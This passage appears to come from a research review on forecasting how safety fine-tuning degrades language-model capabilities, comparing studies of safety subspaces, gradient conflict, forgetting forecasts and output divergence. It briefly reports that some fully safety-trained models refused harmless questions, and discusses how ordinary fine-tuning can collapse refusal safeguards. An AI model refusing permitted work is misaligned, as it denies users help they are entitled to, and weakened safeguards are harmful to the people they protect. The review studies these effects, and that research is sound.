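LoRA avoided most of the damage, although Mistral still lost 3.5 points on MMLU. The MMLU scores of 9.3 and 6.3 are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so those models must often have failed to answer at all. Mou and colleagues found that the fully trained models frequently refused harmless questions.

To explain the difference, the researchers compared the change in each weight matrix with the original matrix. They used singular value decomposition to find the eight input directions that each of the two amplifies most, then recorded the largest cosine between a direction from the change and one from the original. This cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full training.

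That is weaker evidence of separation than it appears, because eight random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually score below 0.1 as well. A low score shows only that the change avoids the original matrix's eight strongest directions, and a capability may depend on thousands of weaker ones. The score is also measured after training and doesn't involve any particular capability, so it can't be used to forecast which capability will degrade.

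A more useful finding from the same work is that LoRA changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, but moved the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor guide to the loss, and Young's single average of activation movement would not show the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

Second, the researchers used LoRA to train Llama on finance or code instead of safety. Both weight changes overlapped more with the original weights than the safety change did, and both lowered general performance more. This is better evidence that overlap matters because the training method was the same each time, but it covers only three datasets, which differ in many other ways.

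### The case against a separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, and took the strongest directions of the difference, along with all combinations of them, as a candidate "safety subspace". They then trained the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers.

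In the first test, they kept only the part of this further change that lay in the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, the retained part should affect harmfulness but have no special effect on mathematics. The table gives the share of the full effect that remained when they kept a quarter of the directions, calculated from their published scores:

| Model | Maths gain, safety directions | Maths gain, random directions | Harm increase, safety directions | Harm increase, random directions |
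|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strengthen whatever the model learns, whether useful or harmful. The results for the two smallest models clearly fit that conclusion. In the other three, the candidate directions increased harm much more than random ones did, but had a smaller effect on mathematics or none. The mathematics figures are imprecise, since a one-point change in accuracy shifts the figure in the last row by 14 percentage points, but the results are consistent with a subspace that is partly specific to safety.

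The second test mixed harmful answers into the mathematics data. Removing the part of the resulting change that lay in the candidate subspace reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together.

The third test measured the overlap between whole changes as an average of squared cosines between their main directions. The change from mathematics training overlapped most with the change from harmful training. When the researchers used models trained specifically for safety, it overlapped most with the safety change. Like Young's rate, this measure ignores sign, so it can't show whether safety and mathematics training would help each other or conflict.

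The researchers compared activations on mathematics problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics. The weight results also held when the researchers used DPO for the safety training, but they checked this on only one small model.

### Do these findings conflict?

Mostly they measure different things:

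| Work | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Average activations on harmful and harmless requests | One direction controls refusal |
| Mou and colleagues | The safety change and the strongest directions of the original weights | Little overlap with LoRA, much more with full training |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | The safety change and changes from other training | Safety and mathematics share directions |
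| Ponkshe and colleagues | The main directions of activations on harmful and mathematical prompts | The two overlap |

The two activation results are compatible. If two long, parallel clouds of points lie side by side, their main directions are identical, so a measure like the one Ponkshe and colleagues use would find complete overlap. The short offset between the clouds would still separate them perfectly, and Arditi and colleagues found an offset of this kind. Ponkshe and colleagues similarly accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model, but deny that this gives safety a stable subspace that developers could edit without affecting anything else.

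Young's theory requires only the weaker claim, because v can control safety and still overlap with capabilities. But it also requires v to stay fixed during training, which the experiments on refusal directions don't test because they use models that have already been trained.

The two weight results come closer to a real disagreement, since Mou and colleagues describe safety as unusually separate and Ponkshe and colleagues describe it as deeply entangled with general learning. However, Mou and colleagues also found substantial overlap when they changed all the weights, as Ponkshe and colleagues did. The two groups also measured different things. Mou and colleagues looked at the input directions a matrix responds to, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions in which training changed its output. Two weight changes can respond to different inputs and still alter the output in the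 same direction.

Researchers still disagree about whether a safety change learned with LoRA would also overlap with a change learned from mathematics. They could test this by using LoRA to train the same model separately on safety and on mathematics, then comparing the two changes. To make a forecast, they would need to keep the sign of each cosine and check it against the change in the mathematics score after safety training.

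## Do measured overlaps predict what language models forget?

Measured overlaps have so far predicted only weakly what language models forget. When researchers trained more than a model's output layer, directly measured overlap predicted forgetting worse than a simple record of which examples the model often forgets. Forecasting methods that learned from earlier fine-tuning runs did somewhat better than that record. In one study, models forgot far more of the questions whose gradients conflicted strongly with the new material, but the study didn't test a simpler predictor. None of this work forecast how safety training would affect each capability.

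### Components that two tasks share

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares the overlap between whole tasks with how much performance on one drops after fine-tuning on another. It uses six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions about a passage and translating English into French. The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others.

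To find the parts of a model that a task depends on, they used a method called edge attribution patching:

1. Run the model on an ordinary input and record the activations.
2. Run it again with the telling words masked, such as "tedious" in a film review.
3. For each connection between two components, combine the change in activation with the gradient of the model's margin for the right answer. This estimates how much the connection matters to that margin.
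4. Keep the 400 connections with the largest estimates.

These 400 connections alone preserved at least 90% of a model's performance on its task. The overlap between two tasks is the share of the 400 that they have in common.

Training on one kind of task generally lowered scores on the other kinds. The paper reports that the loss rose with overlap in all four models, across 24 pairs of unlike tasks, and gives a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2 Small. The losses and overlaps it publishes for each pair do not bear this out. Calculated from those figures, the correlations are:

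| Model | Correlation between overlap and loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.06 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.28 |

With 24 pairs, a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be chance, and only Qwen2's is higher. The real threshold is probably above 0.4 because the pairs reuse the same six datasets. In Llama 2 7B, training on a question-answering set cut the score on a translation set by 88%, and the two sets shared 3.5% of their connections. Training on Yelp reviews cut the score on the same question-answering set by 0.6%, and those two sets shared 44.5%.

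For Llama 3.2 1B, knowing which task the model was about to learn would have helped predict forgetting far more than knowing the overlap. Training on sentiment lowered scores on the other tasks by 81% on average, while training on questions or translation lowered scores on unlike tasks by 11%. The average overlap was almost the same in both cases, at 29% and 28%.

When two tasks were similar, training on one improved the score on the other in 23 of 24 results. Training Qwen2 on Yelp reviews, for example, raised its score on film reviews by 24%, with an overlap of 33.5%. Training it on one of the translation sets lowered its score on a question-answering set by 91%, with a nearly equal overlap of 32.5%. A count of shared connections doesn't show whether training on one task will help or harm the other.

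The researchers also froze the components that two dissimilar tasks shared, trained the rest of the model on the first task and tested it on the second. In all nine combinations they report, the score on the second task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary training, though this recovered only part of the loss. This experiment gives better evidence than the correlations do that shared components contribute to the damage. But freezing any large part of a network limits how far training can change it, and the researchers report no run in which they froze randomly chosen components instead. They also don't show how well the partly frozen models learned the first task.

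None of these results is a forecast, because the researchers identified the important connections in models that they had already fine-tuned.

### Gradient conflict and forgotten questions

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave five Qwen and Llama models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, trained each model on the questions it got wrong, and counted how many of its originally correct answers became wrong. For each of those questions, they also calculated its gradient overlap with the new material, which is negative when the two conflict.

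Among the MMLU questions with negative values, Qwen 2.5 1.5B forgot 49% of the third with the strongest conflict (137 questions) and 1% of the third with the weakest (4 questions). Most of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark showed a wide gap. The clearest exception was Llama 3.2 3B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It forgot 12.6% of the strongest third and 11.1% of the weakest.

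Yang and colleagues don't say when they calculated the gradients. The ranking is a forecast if they did so before training, but gradients calculated later may already reflect the forgetting, because a question that the model has begun to get wrong has a larger gradient.

The model's confidence in its original answers could also explain the gap, and more simply. Gradient overlap is an inner product, so it depends on the size of each gradient as well as its direction, and a correct answer has a larger gradient if the model was barely confident in it. The model could easily forget such an answer whatever it learned next. Ranking the questions by confidence might have separated them almost as well, but the paper doesn't test this.

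Yang and colleagues also published the total gradient overlap for each benchmark, so we can check whether it predicts losses on whole benchmarks. Each cell gives the overlap, followed by the share of correct answers that the model forgot:

| Model | MMLU | MedQA | ARC-C (school science) | CSQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1,159; 21.4% | −2,619; 46.5% | −386; 9.3% | −861; 19.8% |
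| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1,353; 13.0% | −2,781; 25.3% | −332; 27.0% | −573; 12.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −532; 17.5% | −621; 21.9% | −231; 1.7% | −253; 5.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −62,147; 17.0% | −116,334; 13.4% | −88,176; 48.7% | −36,762; 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −2,246; 11.6% | −2,668; 13.2% | −1,427; 8.2% | −1,774; 4.4% |

For the smallest and largest Qwen models, ranking the benchmarks by conflict gives the right order of losses. For Llama 3B, it swaps one neighbouring pair. It fails for the other two models. Qwen 3B, for example, forgot the most on ARC-C, where the conflict was weakest. Four benchmarks per model are too few to estimate how often this ranking would work. Each row also covers four separate training runs, one per benchmark, whereas a forecaster of the alignment tax has to rank several capabilities after the same run.

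The size of the conflict does not predict which models will forget more. On MedQA, the conflict was 44 times larger in Llama 1B than in Llama 3B, but both forgot about 13% of their correct answers. This is probably partly because the researchers chose learning rates based on the size of the gradients. A forecast of how many points a model will lose would have to include the learning rate and the length of training.

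The totals are also small differences between large numbers. For Qwen 3B on ARC-C, the weights where the two gradients agree contribute +2,237 and the weights where they conflict contribute −2,569, for a total of −332. A 10% error in the second figure would change the total by more than three quarters.

To test whether conflict causes forgetting, Yang and colleagues blocked changes during training to any weight where the two gradients disagreed. Qwen 1.5B still learned 168 new MMLU answers, as it had with ordinary training, but it forgot none of the old ones, compared with 188 under ordinary training. The gradients came from the same questions the researchers later tested. When they left about half of the old questions out of the gradient calculation, the model forgot 46 of those, compared with 110 after ordinary training. Conflict measured on some questions therefore gives some information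 about others from the same benchmark, which a forecaster would need, but much of the forgetting remained.

### Forecasting the effect of one correction

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Xisen Jin and Xiang Ren tested forecasts on new cases and compared them with a simple baseline. They used three language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. They corrected one wrong answer at a time, usually with 30 training steps, and checked the effect on 3,600 examples from 36 tasks in the models' earlier training.

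In one case, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods also changed its answer on whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. Jin and Ren traced this to the logits, the raw scores the model gives each possible next piece of text before converting them to probabilities. The correction lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78 on the research question, where neither was a plausible answer. Around a tenth of that change carried over to the weight-loss example, lowering "not" by 0.26 and "duplicates" by 0.40. "Duplicates" had been ahead by only 0.07, so "not" overtook it.

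The paper compares four main ways of forecasting which old examples a correction will make the model forget:

- **Frequency** ignores the new example. It predicts that the model will forget an old example if enough earlier corrections made it do so.
- **Untrained overlap** uses the original model's final hidden representations to calculate how much of the logit change should carry over.
- **Trained overlap** makes the same kind of calculation, but with representations trained on the results of earlier corrections.
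- **Learned similarity** trains an encoder to turn each example into a list of numbers, so that the inner product of two lists predicts forgetting directly. It also includes a term for how often the model forgot the old example before.

Forgotten examples made up only 1 to 10% of the total, so Jin and Ren scored the forecasts by F1 instead of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

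Precision is the share of predicted losses that really happened, and recall is the share of real losses that the method predicted. The scores below are out of 100:

| Model and what training changed | Frequency | Untrained overlap | Trained overlap | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, output layer | 60.0 | 68.4 | 61.1 | 67.8 |
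| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 43.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 48.4 | 12.7 | 40.9 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, output layer | 63.6 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 65.9 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 17.5 | 31.4 | 43.0 |

Untrained overlap is the closest of the four to the measures that French and Young propose. It beat the frequency baseline on two of the three models when training changed only the output layer, where the hidden representations stay fixed and the first-order formula needs no further simplification. It did much worse than the baseline when training changed all the weights or used LoRA, as safety fine-tuning normally does. It also can't be computed until the correction has been made, because it uses the logit change on the corrected example.

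Learned similarity beat frequency in every row, but the margin shrank from 16 points in the first row to under 2 in the last. On kinds of task the forecaster had not seen, it scored 50.1 for BART0, compared with 46.2 for frequency alone. Without its frequency term, the forecaster scored only 34.9. Most of what carried over to new tasks was therefore knowledge of which examples are fragile, and learned similarity added a little.

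Even so, the forecasts were useful. Jin and Ren corrected a series of errors one after another and mixed in old examples that the forecaster expected the model to forget. The table shows the percentage fall in correct answers on the old examples:

| Old examples mixed in | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
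| Random | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Chosen by frequency | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chosen by learned similarity | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Actually forgotten | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

In three of the four columns, choosing which examples to rehearse by learned similarity came fairly close to rehearsing the ones the model actually forgot. This benefit is larger than the F1 scores suggest. A forecaster used this way doesn't have to find every fragile example, because rehearsing some may protect others.

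### Forecasting the effect of a whole task

Safety fine-tuning uses thousands of examples, so single corrections are a limited guide to it. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, separately on each of 85 whole tasks. After each run, they measured how much the loss had risen on each of 141,876 documents from the original training data. They ran similar experiments on other models and arranged the results in a grid with a row for each task and a column for each document.

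They then tested how simple the pattern in the grid was. The simplest model they fitted is:

forgetting ≈ harmfulness of the task × fragility of the document

If this pattern were exact, every task would damage the same documents most, and tasks would differ only in how much damage they did. In the OLMo models, the pattern explained more than half of the variation in forgetting, and adding two more patterns of the same form raised this to at least 69%. The results were also repeatable, since training OLMo 7B again on eight tasks with a different random seed gave losses that correlated at 0.94 with the first set.

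Forgetting was therefore regular enough to predict, but measures of overlap did not predict it. These are the correlations with actual forgetting in OLMo 1B:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.049 |
| Similarity of final-layer representations | 0.021 |
| Gradient conflict between task and document | 0.061 |
| Document's gradient and the actual weight change | −0.003 |

The last measure should have had an advantage because it uses the actual weight change from training. But it is still a first-order forecast, and Jin and Ren measured forgetting after up to 1,000 training steps, by which time curvature may have mattered a lot. They also compressed the gradients by random projection to save storage, and the noise this added could have hidden a weak relationship.

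This seems to contradict the large gap that Yang and colleagues found, but the two tests differ. Yang and colleagues compared the extremes among questions that already conflicted with the new material and came from the same benchmark. Jin and Ren correlated across all their tasks and documents, most of which had little to do with each other. Gradient conflict may identify what a model forgets most within a subject and still be nearly useless for ranking unrelated material. That would make the alignment tax harder to forecast, since mathematics and refusals are mostly unrelated too.

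Jin and Ren got better forecasts from the grid itself, using methods from recommender systems. A shop can guess what a new customer will like from a few ratings and the ratings of similar customers. In the same way, they measured forgetting on 30 documents after training on a new task, and filled in the rest from tasks with similar effects. The baseline was an additive model, which adds an average effect for the task to an average effect for the document. A third method predicted forgetting from the similarity of the texts, and used the same 30 measurements in place of its own predictions for those documents. The table gives the size of a typical error, so lower is better:

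| Model | Tasks | Additive baseline | Matrix factorization | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Familiar kinds | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| | New kinds | 2.81 | 2.82 | 3.53 |
| OLMo 7B | Familiar kinds | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.44 |
| | New kinds | 5.83 | 5.76 | 6.16 |
| MPT 7B | Familiar kinds | 13.33 | 10.41 | 13.86 |
| | New kinds | 10.02 | 7.03 | 10.59 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Familiar kinds | 15.57 | 13.74 | 13.94 |
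| | New kinds | 38.90 | 40.47 | 41.22 |

Matrix factorization, which extends the multiplication formula to several patterns, cut the error by 22 to 30% for MPT but barely improved on the baseline for the OLMo base models. Text similarity beat the baseline in only one row and did worse on every new kind of task. Combining it with the grid methods usually helped slightly, so the texts seem to contain some extra information.

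These forecasts are made after training, because the 30 measurements come from a model that has already learned the new task. Jin and Ren also tried a version that needs less compute, taking the measurements after a tenth of the training. This would give a safety team an early warning during the run.

Simple baselines may become less useful as models improve. Three patterns explained more than 88% of the variation in forgetting in the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75% in OLMo 7B and about 65% in OLMo 2. What newer models forget depends more on what they are learning, which leaves more for a good measure of overlap to explain.

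In most of the experiments, rehearsing the documents with the highest forecast losses reduced forgetting significantly more than rehearsing random ones. Choosing documents by gradient overlap, which Jin and Ren tried on OLMo 1B, was no better than choosing at random.

The benefit of forecast-guided rehearsal did not extend to instruction following, the capability that declined most. Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo 7B Instruct separately on four new datasets and averaged the results. Two of the datasets contain mathematics, and the other two, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, teach a model which requests to refuse. The average IFEval score for instruction following fell from 39.9 to 21.0, while GPQA rose from 26.4 to 28.0. With forecast-guided rehearsal, IFEval reached only 21.1. An accurate forecast of the loss on individual training examples may therefore be of little use for predicting benchmark scores.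 The published averages don't show how much of the IFEval drop came from the refusal data.

### Does similarity predict the loss of safety?

Researchers have studied overlap and safety more directly in the opposite direction, where ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the representations of safety-training data with those of later fine-tuning data in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. When the two were very similar, the later training weakened the safeguards much more. Low similarity reduced the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%.

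Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed a team that trains a model on a new skill and on safety data together. They proved an upper limit on how much of the skill the safety data can cost:

capability loss ≤ λ × Σ (frequency of the prompt in the safety data) × (disagreement between the two desired answers)

Here λ is the weight the team gives to safety, and the sum covers only prompts that could appear in both datasets. Disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The limit therefore depends on both how much the inputs overlap and how much the required answers conflict.

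If the datasets share no prompts, the limit is zero. This follows from the proof's assumption that a model can give the ideal answers to both sets of prompts at once, which leaves out interference through shared weights. Mathematics problems and harmful requests share practically no prompts, so the theorem would predict that refusal training causes no loss of mathematical ability, but Huang and colleagues measured such a loss in reasoning models.

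Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B, using Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, as the alignment data. Fine-tuning on code, which had little in common with Orca, caused a smaller capability loss than fine-tuning on general instructions, which resembled it. However, the experiment didn't involve refusals, and it used only a few datasets, which differ in many ways besides their overlap with Orca.

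Neither result shows how well overlap would forecast the alignment tax. The inner product of two tasks' gradients doesn't depend on which task comes first if we calculate both gradients at the same weights, but safety fine-tuning and later fine-tuning on a new skill start from different weights. Before safety fine-tuning, the model already does well on its general abilities and has a lot to learn about refusing. Before the later fine-tuning, it already refuses well and has to learn the new skill. Its errors, and therefore its gradients, are different in the two cases.

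The outcomes also differ. Hsiung and colleagues predict a single result, the loss of safeguards, across different combinations of data. A forecaster of the alignment tax has one safety dataset and must predict which of many capabilities will degrade. Similarity could predict the loss of safeguards well and still rank the capabilities badly.

### The missing test

As far as we know, nobody has measured the overlap between safety data and several capabilities before safety training, forecast the change in each capability, and then checked the forecasts. Young's tax rate is also untested. The closest studies each lack something:

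| Work | Was overlap measured before training? | Was the new task safety? | What did it try to predict? | Was there a simple baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* | No | No | Scores on whole tasks | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Not stated | No | Single questions | No |
| *What Will My Model Forget?* | Yes, for learned similarity | No | Single examples | Yes |
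| Jin and Ren | Yes, for text and gradient similarity | In a few of the tasks | Single documents and examples | Yes |

Researchers could run a small version of the missing test with existing results. Sun and colleagues have published the losses from safety training for Llama and Qwen, and the original models are public. Researchers could measure the gradient overlap between the refusals and each benchmark in those models, then record their forecasts before comparing them with the published losses. The forecasts for Llama's supervised run would be worth using only if their average error were below 2.0 points, the average error from assuming that Llama will lose as much as Qwen.

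Six general benchmarks would still be a small sample. Thede and colleagues found that most earlier studies of forgetting tested only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in practice, so a convincing test would need new measurements of many more capabilities.

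## What besides overlap decides how much is lost?

How much a model loses also depends on how far training moves it. That distance grows with the learning rate, the length of training and the gap between the training text and what the model would have written itself. In some experiments, a single measure of movement explained most of the variation in total forgetting. But such a measure gives only one value per training run, so it can't show whether instruction following or science will degrade more. The measures that fit best also can't be taken until training is under way, and measurements from the start of a run can become unreliable within a few dozen steps.

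### An accurate local model that failed

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Jianchang Su and Wei Zhang tried to forecast which individual facts a model would forget. They taught language models 320 associations between invented names and four possible labels, and chose 64 of them to track. They then trained the models on 128 new associations of the same kind. In other runs, they tracked 64 true facts that a model already knew while they trained it on false statements about other subjects. For each tracked fact they recorded a margin:

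margin = log-probability of the right answer − log-probability of the strongest wrong answer

The model forgets the fact when the margin falls below zero.

They ran the full second stage of training once as a reference, then repeated it with small nudges to the weights in eight directions and recorded how far each nudge moved each margin. These response coefficients gave the first-order forecasts described earlier, which correlated with the measured effects of small weight changes at 0.974 to 0.998. The eight directions came from the gradients of some of the tracked facts. With random directions, the correlation was only 0.057 because the effects were smaller than the rounding noise in the model's arithmetic.

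All five predictions that Su and Zhang built on this local model missed the criteria they had set in advance, some narrowly and some badly:

- They forecast the probability that the model would forget each fact. The average error was 0.060, just over the limit of 0.05, and every error was a false alarm.
- They expected facts whose response coefficients drifted most to have the largest forecast errors. The rank correlation had been 0.639 in earlier data, but was 0.075 on 128 new facts.
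- They predicted that changing the direction of random noise in the training would change the forgetting rate by 14.5 percentage points. It changed by 3.2.
- They predicted that two models with identical margins would go on to forget in the same way. They did not, so current scores don't contain everything that decides later losses.
- They predicted how two copies of a model would drift apart. They got the amount roughly right but not the direction.

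How far the weights moved explains much of this. In Qwen3 0.6B, the researchers checked the local model for weight changes up to a size of 0.08, where its error was already 37%. Forgetting a typical fact required a change of about 1.4. Random variation alone moved the weights by about 0.77 in an ordinary 40-step run, so every run left the checked region whether or not Qwen3 forgot anything.

The researchers also proved a limit on what any local model can promise:

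error in a forecast probability ≤ chance of leaving the checked region + accumulated error inside it

If training always leaves the region, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. More precise measurements at the start would not help, because two networks that behave identically inside the region can behave differently outside it.

### A bound that allows for changing responses

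Su and Zhang then set themselves an easier task. Instead of forecasting what would happen to a fact, they calculated an upper limit on the probability that its margin would fall below 0.01, just short of being forgotten:

probability ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2 × (V + c × (a − R)/3)))

- **a** is the safety margin, or how far the fact stayed above 0.01 at its lowest point in the reference run.
- **V** estimates how much the random order of the training examples spreads out the final margin, as a variance.
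- **c** is the most that random variation in one training step can move the final margin.
- **R** limits how far the margin could shift because the response coefficients themselves change during the run.

The formula applies only if R is smaller than a. A fact is certified as safe if the limit is below 5%. Suppose a is 0.6, V is 0.02 and c is 0.03. If the responses never change, R is zero and the limit is 0.1%. The limit rises to 3.6% when R is 0.2, so the fact still passes, and to 14% when R is 0.3, so the fact fails.

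They tested this in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. In nearly all of them they repeated the training 32 times with the examples in different orders. They also tested a simplified version that sets R to zero:

| Version | Facts certified | Conditions where it failed | Times a model forgot a certified fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 81.0% | 14 | 344 in 118,928 |
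| Complete | 23.8% | 0 | 0 in 34,256 |

The simplified version failed on 34 facts, all of which had R at least as large as a. On those facts, margins varied between runs by a median of 14.6 times what the local model predicted. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so they ran 43 new conditions to check it. The complete version held in all of them, but the simplified one failed on only three facts, too few to say much about where failures occur. Most facts with a large R survived anyway, so the complete version is safe partly because it leaves so many facts uncertified.

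Passing the test in a single condition is also weak evidence, because the researchers counted a failure for a fact with a 5% limit only if the model forgot it in at least eight of the 32 runs. The pooled count of zero in 34,256 is more convincing.

The method is hard to use as a forecast because it needs a complete reference run. A team that plans to train only once would see what the model forgot before it could calculate the bound. The method also leaves out any fact that the model forgets in the reference run. The nudged runs take as much compute as 38 ordinary runs when each run is 40 steps long, and as much as 68 when each is 80 steps long, because the number of training steps they need grows with the square of the run's length. The bound is more useful to someone who will repeat the same training many times from one starting point.

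The runs were also short and used plain gradient descent, with one learning rate for every weight. Most language-model fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant, which adjusts each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients. Doubling a nudge roughly doubled its effect throughout the run with plain gradient descent, but only for about the first ten steps with Adam.

Chance also limits how accurate a forecast can be. When Su and Zhang changed only the random seed, the number of times Llama 3.2 1B forgot a tracked fact ranged from 0 to 210. The seed affected the starting weights and the order of the examples. A forecast based only on the model, the data and the settings would be the same for all those runs.

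### Curvature can create overlap during training

Training can damage an ability that it doesn't overlap with at first. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how this could happen when harmless training data, such as mathematics problems, weakens a model's safeguards. They assume that safety is sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, and that the new task's gradient starts at right angles to all of them. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by about:

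−t × g + ½t² × (C × g)

Here g is the new task's initial gradient, and C is the curvature of its loss. The first term doesn't move the weights along the sensitive directions, but if C × g points partly along them, the second term does, by an amount proportional to t².

The original model is at its best on the protected ability, so a small movement in the sensitive directions causes damage proportional to the square of its size. Without direct overlap at the start, that movement grows with t² early in training, so the damage grows with t⁴. With direct overlap from the start, the movement would grow with t and the damage with t².

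Curvature can change which ability loses more as training continues. Suppose that by time t, one ability has lost t² points through direct overlap and another has lost 0.1 × t⁴ points through curvature. At time 1 the losses are 1 and 0.1 points, and at time 4 they are 16 and 25.6. A team that measured overlap at the start, or tested the model early in the run, would have protected the first ability even though the second ends up losing more.

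Springer and colleagues prove that the damage follows if the curvature points the wrong way, but they don't show how often the curvature does so. The fourth-power rate applies only early in training, and their experiments test other parts of the theory. Their overlap score uses the weight changes from completed training, so it isn't a forecast, and it did not clearly track the loss of safety when they trained with LoRA. The same algebra would apply to any well-learned capability that safety training might damage, but they tested only the loss of safety.

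### How far the outputs move

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for one measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task:

divergence = average over prompts of Σ p₀(answer) × log(p₀(answer) / p(answer))

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and p is the trained model's. Suppose a model begins 80% of its answers with "Sure" and 20% with "Sorry". If training changes these shares to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.03. If it changes them to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.83.

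They ran their main comparison on a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits. For the digits, any even label counted as right for an even number, and any odd label for an odd one. They then trained it further on digits alone, about 500 times with each method, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each candidate measurement, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained:

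| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| The same, with the two models swapped in the formula | 0.93 |
| Change in the weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in the activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The low figures for activations matter for the overlap explanation because they show that how far hidden representations move is a poor guide to the loss. The direction they move in may be more important.

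The researchers also tested the effect of divergence by intervening on the training labels. For each digit, they calculated the correct labels closest to the original network's probabilities and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, which had caused less forgetting than ordinary supervised training. This is stronger evidence than the fitted curve, but it doesn't explain why divergence on digits should damage clothing recognition, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why. In the small network, training steps that caused more divergence also pointed more towards higher clothing loss, so divergence may predict forgetting partly because it correlates with gradient conflict.

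The fit was weaker in language models. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, R² was 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 in 18 runs on two small models, or a linear R² of about 0.27. Much of that correlation came from the contrast between reinforcement learning, which had low divergence and little forgetting, and supervised training. Among the 12 supervised runs, the correlation calculated from the paper's published figures is 0.37, which could easily be due to chance.

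Divergence seems especially hard to compare between tasks. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on its own correct answers to MMLU questions gave a divergence of 3 and lowered its performance on other tasks by 14 points. Training it the same way on instruction following gave a divergence of 25 but lowered its performance on other tasks by only 3 points. Part of the problem may be that divergence adds up over the length of an answer.

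A team can measure divergence only once the model has changed, but Shenfeld and colleagues' proof contains a related quantity that exists beforehand. If training makes every answer acceptable, the smallest possible divergence for a prompt, with the two models swapped in the formula, is:

−log(probability that the original model gives an acceptable answer)

This minimum is 0.11 if a model already refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and 1.61 if it refuses 20% of the time. A developer could estimate the minimum from the model's refusal rate before safety training, but supervised training on refusals from another source can move the model much further.

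### Who wrote the training text

On-policy training uses text that the current model has just written. Reinforcement learning normally works this way, while supervised fine-tuning normally uses text from people or other models. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three tasks with each method. The supervised answers came from a larger Llama model. The table shows the average number of points lost on tasks other than the one in training, with negative numbers for gains:

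| Trained on | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 27.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 38.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 36.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

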